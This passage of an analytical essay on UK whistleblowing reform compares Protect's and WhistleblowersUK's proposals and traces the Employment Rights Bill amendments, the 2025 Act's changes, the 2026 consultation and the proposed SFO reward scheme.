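The electrician who lost a client after warning about its wiring would find it much easier to get compensation under this bill than under PIDA. She would have six months to complain to the Office. If the Office found that she had suffered a detriment, it would have to assume that her warning was the reason unless the client proved otherwise. It could then order the client to compensate her, with no upper limit. The client could appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, but it would have to argue against the Office there as well as the electrician.

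Kramer promised that this would be far quicker than an employment tribunal. It probably would be if the employer accepted the decision. But the appeal tribunal would have to consider the case afresh, so an employer with enough money could still insist on a second full examination and then appeal again on points of law. The right to a fresh hearing is also the bill's main protection against bias in the Office, so limiting it to save time would strengthen Protect's objection.

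The Office's funding creates another conflict. Its civil fines, up to 10% of an organisation's turnover or £18 million, whichever is lower, would go directly to the Office. WhistleblowersUK replies that any surplus would go to the Treasury, but neither Kramer's 2022 bill nor the group's own draft contains such a rule. WhistleblowersUK compares the Office to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, but explains in the same reply that this regulator is funded mainly by fees and hands its fines to the Treasury. The fines might also be a poor source of income. Under Kramer's bill, the Office could fine only people who disobeyed its notices and orders, so it would earn least when employers cooperated.

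The Conservative government objected that one body could not have the expertise to oversee more than 80 prescribed persons. Kramer answered that the Office would be small, would work through regulators, and would investigate only where no regulator was available. But the text of her bill would also let the Office investigate whenever a whistleblower reasonably believed they were suffering retaliation, when evidence was at risk, or when the Office saw a serious danger to the public. Kramer and April both reported that regulators liked the idea, but neither quoted a regulator saying so.

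Protect similarly argued in *Back Bench Business Debate, Westminster Hall, 22nd March 2023* (2023) that a single Office could not replace all the prescribed persons without a great deal of money and expertise. Kramer's bill did not propose to replace them, and WhistleblowersUK says the Office would complement existing regulators. Cost is still a concern because the Office would have to handle retaliation complaints from every part of the economy.

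### Criminal offences

Whitford's bill would have made it a crime to victimise a whistleblower. Protect objected that prosecutors would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult when an employer can point to another reason for its actions. It also feared that the threat of prosecution would make whistleblowing seem less normal. Australia had introduced similar offences in 2014, and Protect said in 2020 that they had not yet led to any prosecutions. This suggests that such cases are hard to bring, though the offences might still have deterred some employers.

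Under Whitford's bill, people who failed to investigate a concern adequately could also go to prison. Protect pointed out that this would make it hard to recruit anyone to an employer's whistleblowing team. Kramer's 2022 bill has no such offence. It also makes the difficulty over proof less important, since a whistleblower could get compensation from the Office without anyone being convicted.

The remaining offence is intentionally or recklessly causing a whistleblower detriment, which carries a maximum sentence of 18 months in prison. The bill defines detriment as anything that causes "disadvantage, loss or harm", so the offence could cover something as minor as leaving a whistleblower off a project. WhistleblowersUK believes that fines and prison sentences would end impunity. Protect prefers civil penalties in most cases, and notes that the criminal law already covers the worst conduct,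 such as serious harassment. The 2022 bill also contains a drafting error. It allows the Office to prosecute offences "specified in Part 3", but Part 3 is about appeals and the offences are in Part 5.

### People outside the workplace

Protect and its rivals disagree less about who should be protected than the slogans suggest. Protect's bill covers many people besides employees, so the groups that only its rivals would cover are mainly customers, patients' families and other members of the public. Under Kramer's 2022 bill, for example, a parent who reported a danger at her child's school could ask the Office for help if the school retaliated by banning her from the premises, even if she did not volunteer there.

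Raphael repeated Protect's argument that workers know more and risk more. This is a good reason to give them strong employment rights, but it does not explain why the parent should have no remedy. Protect's worry about disrupting existing complaints systems is a better argument, but its strength depends on how well those systems deal with retaliation, and neither side has produced much evidence on this.

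### Protect's support for a central body

When Kramer introduced her first bill, Gardiner called for "an independent but central body" to improve standards. Protect got a chance to propose one in March 2022, when the government rushed an economic crime bill through Parliament after Russia invaded Ukraine. Protect (2022) first asked for standards for regulators and suggested a central place to report economic crime. Two days later, MPs tabled amendments to create a Commission for the Protection of Whistleblowers. Pepper-Parsons writes in *The Economic Crime Bill* that Protect helped draft the amendments and that they had cross-party support, but the government was not persuaded.

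Protect returned to the idea in January 2026 in a briefing on the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which would require public officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations. Protect (2026) cites the case of Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official who went to the BBC about the withdrawal from Afghanistan because she did not trust her department to investigate and had no body outside the civil service to take her concerns to. A tribunal later found that the Foreign Office had unfairly dismissed her. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended an independent statutory commissioner to investigate concerns about defence and national security. Protect called this a good model for the wider civil service.

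This commissioner would have a much smaller remit than the one in Protect's 2019 bill. Protect asked MPs to support two amendments. One would have required public bodies to ensure that officials could safely give information to inquiries, and the other would have made them tell staff where to report concerns and how the law protected them. Neither would have created a commissioner. WhistleblowersUK asked for a full Office of the Whistleblower in its written evidence on the same bill.

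## The Employment Rights Bill and the government consultation, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising in its manifesto to strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and that October the new government published its Employment Rights Bill. A government bill was far more likely to pass than private member's bills like those Protect and its rivals had been pursuing. Protect's *The Long Road to Reform* calls the Employment Rights Bill "the main vehicle" for improving the law.

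The Bill made it clear that workers could blow the whistle on sexual harassment. Protect welcomed this but called the Bill "another missed opportunity", because employers would still have no duty to investigate what whistleblowers told them.

The charity drafted three amendments. One would require all employers to take "reasonable steps" to investigate whistleblowers' concerns. Another would protect self-employed people, office holders, non-executive directors, trustees, trade union representatives and job applicants. The third would change the test for automatic unfair dismissal, so that whistleblowing needed to be only "one of the reasons" for the dismissal, rather than the main one. None of the amendments needed a new public body, which probably made them easier to win support for than the Commissioner in the 2019 bill.

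### A dismissal with two reasons

Suppose a warehouse supervisor is often late, and her manager is thinking about dismissing her. She then reports that untrained staff are driving the forklifts, which annoys him enough that he dismisses her. If the tribunal finds that the lateness was the main reason, her claim for automatic unfair dismissal fails, even though she might have kept her job if she had said nothing. Under Protect's test she would win, because the report was one of the reasons. If the manager had not known about the report, she would lose under either test.

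One risk is that employees who expect to be sacked will make a report to protect themselves. They would still need a reasonable belief in what they reported, and a tribunal could reduce the supervisor's compensation if the company would soon have dismissed her for lateness anyway. Protect was more concerned about cases in which the employer's other reason for the dismissal results from the whistleblowing. Whistleblowers often upset people, and employers can then blame the dismissal on the whistleblower's behaviour or a breakdown in working relationships.

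### The Commons

Liberal Democrat MPs Steve Darling and Sarah Gibson proposed the wider scope and the new dismissal test in the Commons committee. According to Protect's *A small step forward, but will the Lords leap on whistleblowing reform*, the committee agreed to all 149 government amendments and none of the 115 from the opposition.

Justin Madders, the minister in charge of the Bill, said he could not easily accept the new dismissal test before studying its effects, since many other claims for automatic unfair dismissal rely on the existing one. Protect replied that the law has long treated whistleblowing differently. Parliament could change the test for whistleblowers alone, since that test has its own section in the 1996 Act, but other groups might then ask for the same treatment. For example, an employee sacked for refusing to work in serious danger also has to show that the refusal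 was the main reason for the dismissal, and ministers would have to explain why a whistleblower should have an easier case to prove.

Madders, the minister, rejected the wider scope because of a "plethora of unintended consequences and knock-on effects". Protect doubted that widening the scope would lead to a flood of claims, and said that people without protection might stay silent. Madders conceded that a look at whistleblowing law was "long-overdue", and said he had recently met Protect.

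At the next stage, when all MPs could debate the Bill, Labour backbencher Alex Sobel tabled the duty to investigate as a new clause, arguing that the existing law helps whistleblowers only "after-the-event". Julian Smith, a former Conservative cabinet minister, asked whether the government would consider adopting it. Madders answered that the government had "begun to consider it". Protect later applied this answer to all its amendments in *Lords support for whistleblowing amendments*, but Smith had asked only about the duty to investigate.

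### The Lords and the Grant Thornton review

Lord Wills, a former Labour minister, tabled versions of all three amendments for the Lords committee in May 2025. Baroness Kramer presented them late in the evening. Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, spoke for the wider scope, and the crossbencher Lord Cromwell backed all three. Nicky Morgan, a former Conservative cabinet minister, also spoke in support. Ministers resisted the changes but did not rule them out permanently.

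At the next stage, in July, peers had two whistleblowing amendments to consider, as well as a government clause on NDAs. Kramer's amendment 95 would have created an Office of the Whistleblower within a year, with powers to set and enforce standards, receive disclosures and support whistleblowers. It would also have made it an offence to harm a whistleblower intentionally or recklessly, with fines of up to 10% of an organisation's global turnover. In the debate of 14 July, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Kramer thanked WhistleblowersUK and several senior barristers for help with the drafting. She also said the Office would cover everyone, "worker or not", but the amendment defined a whistleblower as a worker. It also gave the employment tribunal jurisdiction over the new offence, although the tribunal does not try crimes.

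Kramer did not put amendment 95 to a vote. She told peers on 16 July that the government had just published its long-awaited review of the whistleblowing framework and now had "no choice" but to begin fundamental reform.

The Conservative government had launched this review in March 2023 and commissioned the accountancy firm Grant Thornton to carry it out. The researchers gathered evidence that autumn, but the Department for Business and Trade did not publish *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* until 14 July 2025. In *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, Harris, Morris and colleagues judge the law against its three original aims: helping people to report wrongdoing, protecting them when they do, and encouraging workplaces to act on the reports. They describe a "complex and challenging landscape".

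*Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*, by the law firm BDBF, reports complaints about unclear definitions, as well as suggestions for a central body and financial incentives. *Whistleblowing* (2025), by the law firm Hill Dickinson, covers the suggestions on tribunals, which concern the burden of proof, fines, legal costs and NDAs in settlements. Many of these overlap with Protect's programme. The review relied heavily on interviews and focus groups, and the department did not verify what participants said, so it is better evidence of what people involved with the system think of it than of how often the system fails. The review also made no formal recommendations, so Kramer was probably too optimistic about how far it would bind ministers.

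She did press amendment 96, which Wills had drafted with Protect and which she called an interim attempt to patch the worst gaps in the law. The full text is in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate*. Ministers would have had six months from the passing of the Act to make regulations that would "extend the circumstances in which an employee is considered unfairly dismissed" after whistleblowing and require employers to take reasonable steps to investigate disclosures. They would also have had to publish guidance on what "reasonable steps" meant. The regulations would have applied to any employer that met at least one of four conditions:

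- 50 or more employees
- an annual turnover or balance sheet total of £10 million or more
- operations in financial services
- some other vulnerability to money laundering or terrorist financing

The Lords passed it on 16 July by 248 votes to 150. Protect's *Lords vote to introduce a duty to investigate whistleblowing* (2025) cites a YouGov poll in which 66% of adults supported a law requiring employers to investigate all whistleblowing concerns and only 3% opposed it. The other 31% had no strong feelings or did not know.

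Amendment 96 was much weaker than what Protect had first proposed. It did not protect any new groups. The duty to investigate no longer applied to all employers, so it would not have covered many of the small firms that Protect's callers had accused of furlough fraud. As Stephenson Harwood's *The Employment Rights Bill* (2025) points out, the amendment did not indicate how the dismissal test should change, so ministers could have chosen a test less generous than "one of the reasons".

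The size conditions applied to dismissals too. If the supervisor's warehouse belonged to a firm with 30 staff and a turnover of £4 million, the new test would probably not have helped her, whereas someone sacked in the same way by a larger company might have won. Limiting the duty to investigate by firm size makes some sense, because investigations take time and staff, but it is harder to see why size should affect whether a dismissal is fair.

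### The Commons removes the clause

Amendment 96 became Lords Amendment 46 when the Bill returned to the Commons. It can be confused with the government's clause on NDAs, which ministers had tabled as amendment 46 and which became Lords Amendment 22.

In a joint letter that September, Protect asked the government to keep the duty to investigate, require organisations to have a whistleblowing procedure and add a statutory code of practice. But ministers had already decided to overturn all the changes peers had made against the government's wishes. Peter Kyle, the new business secretary, told MPs on 15 September that Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers had "joined forces to undermine" the Bill, according to Parallel Parliament. That description did not fit the whistleblowing clause, which a Labour peer had drafted to give workers more rights.

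MPs removed the clause that day by 314 votes to 178. Valerie Vaz, a Labour MP who had chaired the Bill's committee and so could not vote, lists twelve votes on Lords amendments in *Employment Rights Bill*, and this was the closest. Protect's *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* records that the Conservatives, Liberal Democrats, Reform and the Greens all voted to keep the clause. Some of this support may have come from a wish to defeat the government, and we cannot infer from it what a Conservative or Reform government would do.

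The Commons' formal reason was that it was "inappropriate to make changes in the manner proposed". It objected to the method and left open whether the changes were a good idea. There was a reasonable case for this objection, because the amendment would have given ministers only six months to design a new dismissal test and consult on it.

On 28 October the Lords agreed without a vote not to insist on the clause, though they could have sent it back again. Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025) records that the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra offered Kramer a meeting and said that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as it could be". Madders had used almost the same words in a debate on 2 July, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), though he was acknowledging what other MPs had said. Kate Dearden, who by then was responsible for employment rights, repeated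 the point in a written answer in November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025), but none of the three said when the law would change.

### What the 2025 Act changed

The Bill became the Employment Rights Act 2025 on 18 December, according to the HR information service Brightmine. The Act contains none of Protect's three amendments, but it helps whistleblowers in other ways.

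Since 6 April 2026, sexual harassment has been on the list of wrongdoing that workers can report. The government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet* explains that workers previously had to fit such a report under another heading, such as a danger to health and safety. Protect overstates the change when it says that "all complaints" of sexual harassment now qualify for protection, because the worker must still reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. The new entry should avoid arguments about which heading applies. It is a smaller change than adding gross waste and abuse of authority, as Protect's 2019 bill proposed, because many harassment reports could already qualify.

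The Act also limits NDAs. A term in an agreement between a worker and an employer will be void so far as it stops the worker talking about harassment or discrimination at work, or about how the employer responded. This applies whoever the worker tells. Someone who has signed a settlement could tell a journalist that her manager harassed a colleague, despite the NDA. To tell the same journalist that the manager had falsified the accounts, she would still have to meet PIDA's conditions for going public. The Act therefore gives Protect only part of what it asked for, which was clearer protection against NDAs for every kind of public interest concern.

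Kramer used the film producer Harvey Weinstein to illustrate another gap in the NDA clause. It would not have covered an actress he interviewed for a part, because she would not have been a worker, but it would have covered an employee of his company who spoke out on her behalf. Ministers can extend the rule to some other people. They can also allow certain NDAs, which the Act calls "excepted agreements", because some victims want confidentiality. *Discrimination and harassment changes*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the government opened a consultation on both questions on 15 April 2026. The ban was not yet in force.

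The Act comes closest to Protect's 2019 bill on time limits. Whistleblowers now have six months to bring most tribunal claims, up from three, if the dismissal or other treatment they complain of happened on or after 1 October 2026. A dismissed employee still has only seven days to apply for interim relief, which leaves little time to find a lawyer and gather evidence.

A late compromise between unions, employers and ministers may also matter to whistleblowers. It reduces the service an employee needs before claiming *ordinary* unfair dismissal from two years to six months, and removes the cap on compensation, which Lloyd gave as 52 weeks' pay or £118,223. An ordinary claim will therefore be a better alternative for an employee who cannot prove that whistleblowing was the main reason for her dismissal. The change would not necessarily help the supervisor, whose employer could argue that sacking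 her for repeated lateness was fair.

### The consultation of October 2026

Protect kept pressing for reform after the Act passed. It argues, among other things, that ignoring whistleblowers costs taxpayers money because the state often has to "pick up the pieces" when an organisation fails. The argument is plausible, but any estimate of the cost depends on how much of the damage an early investigation would have prevented. If a company was already close to collapse when the whistleblower spoke up, most of the cost may have been unavoidable.

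The government announced on 15 April 2026 that it would consult on the framework that summer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). The consultation opened on 12 October and closes on 8 January 2027. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) says it covers both the law in the 1996 Act and a proposed scheme under which the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, would pay people for information. The law firm Osborne Clarke summarises the options, which compare with Protect's demands as follows:

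| | Protect's demand | Option in the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on reports | All employers must take reasonable steps to investigate | Employers covered by a new duty must follow up disclosures |
| Internal procedures | Required from employers with 50 or more employees | Required from private employers with 50 or more employees and all public employers |
| Who is protected | Self-employed people, job applicants, trustees and others | Additional groups |
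| Reports to trade unions | Protected | Protected through a route of their own |
| Interim relief | Available for detriments as well as dismissals | Dismissed employees get 14 days to apply |
| Penalties for employers | Civil fines | Civil penalties |

The duty to follow up sounds weaker than a duty to investigate, since it would not require a formal investigation of every disclosure. Employers would have to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to assess the report and decide what to do. In most cases the two duties would probably require the same action. If a worker reports that a machine has lost its safety guard, the sensible response under either duty is to check the machine.

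The size threshold, which would exempt private firms with fewer than 50 employees, matters more. Osborne Clarke does not mention the alternative tests for turnover and financial services in the Lords amendment. That amendment would have covered an investment firm with 20 staff, but the new duty might not. The government is also considering exemptions for employers that already follow equivalent rules, and may phase the duty in.

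Osborne Clarke's list does not include a change to the dismissal test or the burden of proof, or a Whistleblowing Commissioner. If the government goes ahead with civil penalties, some public body will have to impose them. Protect's 2019 bill would have given that job to the Commissioner.

One option would make it easier for workers to report to regulators by dropping the requirement that they reasonably believe their information is substantially true. A bookkeeper who sees payments to an unfamiliar company could then report them to a regulator as possible bribes without being fairly sure that they are. The government also wants views on whether the list of wrongdoing adequately covers corruption and risks from AI. It proposes to keep the public interest test but may give clearer guidance on it.

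### Paying whistleblowers

The SFO scheme follows a review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC. Nick Ephgrave, the SFO's director until earlier in 2026, had pushed for rewards like those in the United States. To qualify, information would have to be significant and original, and lead to a successful outcome against a company, such as a conviction or an agreement to pay a penalty and avoid prosecution. The informant would get a share of the fine or penalty, but the government has not decided how large the share should be or whether to cap it. It is also asking whether to make it a crime to submit false reports under the scheme or to harass people who use it.

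*'Moral hazard'* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) found lawyers sceptical of the scheme. Jo Mackie of the law firm Michelmores called it "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question the motives of a whistleblower who stood to make money. This could be a problem in court if the prosecution relied mainly on the informant's word, but less of one if the informant mainly showed investigators which documents to look for.

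Protect does not oppose rewards for whistleblowers and accepts that they may bring regulators more information, but it does not treat them as a substitute for better protection. It wants any scheme to be monitored and to come with published guidance that uses real examples to show how payments are calculated. It also wants sanctions for employers who retaliate. When the government's 2025 anti-corruption strategy left the question of incentives to Fisher, Protect complained that the strategy gave no detail on safeguards. The charity said more than two thirds of the whistleblowers who call its advice line report serious retaliation.

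The scheme would be open to people who are not workers, wherever they live. A self-employed accountant who reported a client for bribery could therefore receive a share of the fine, perhaps years later. But if the client cancelled her contract in the meantime, she would probably have no claim under PIDA unless the government also widened the definition of "worker".
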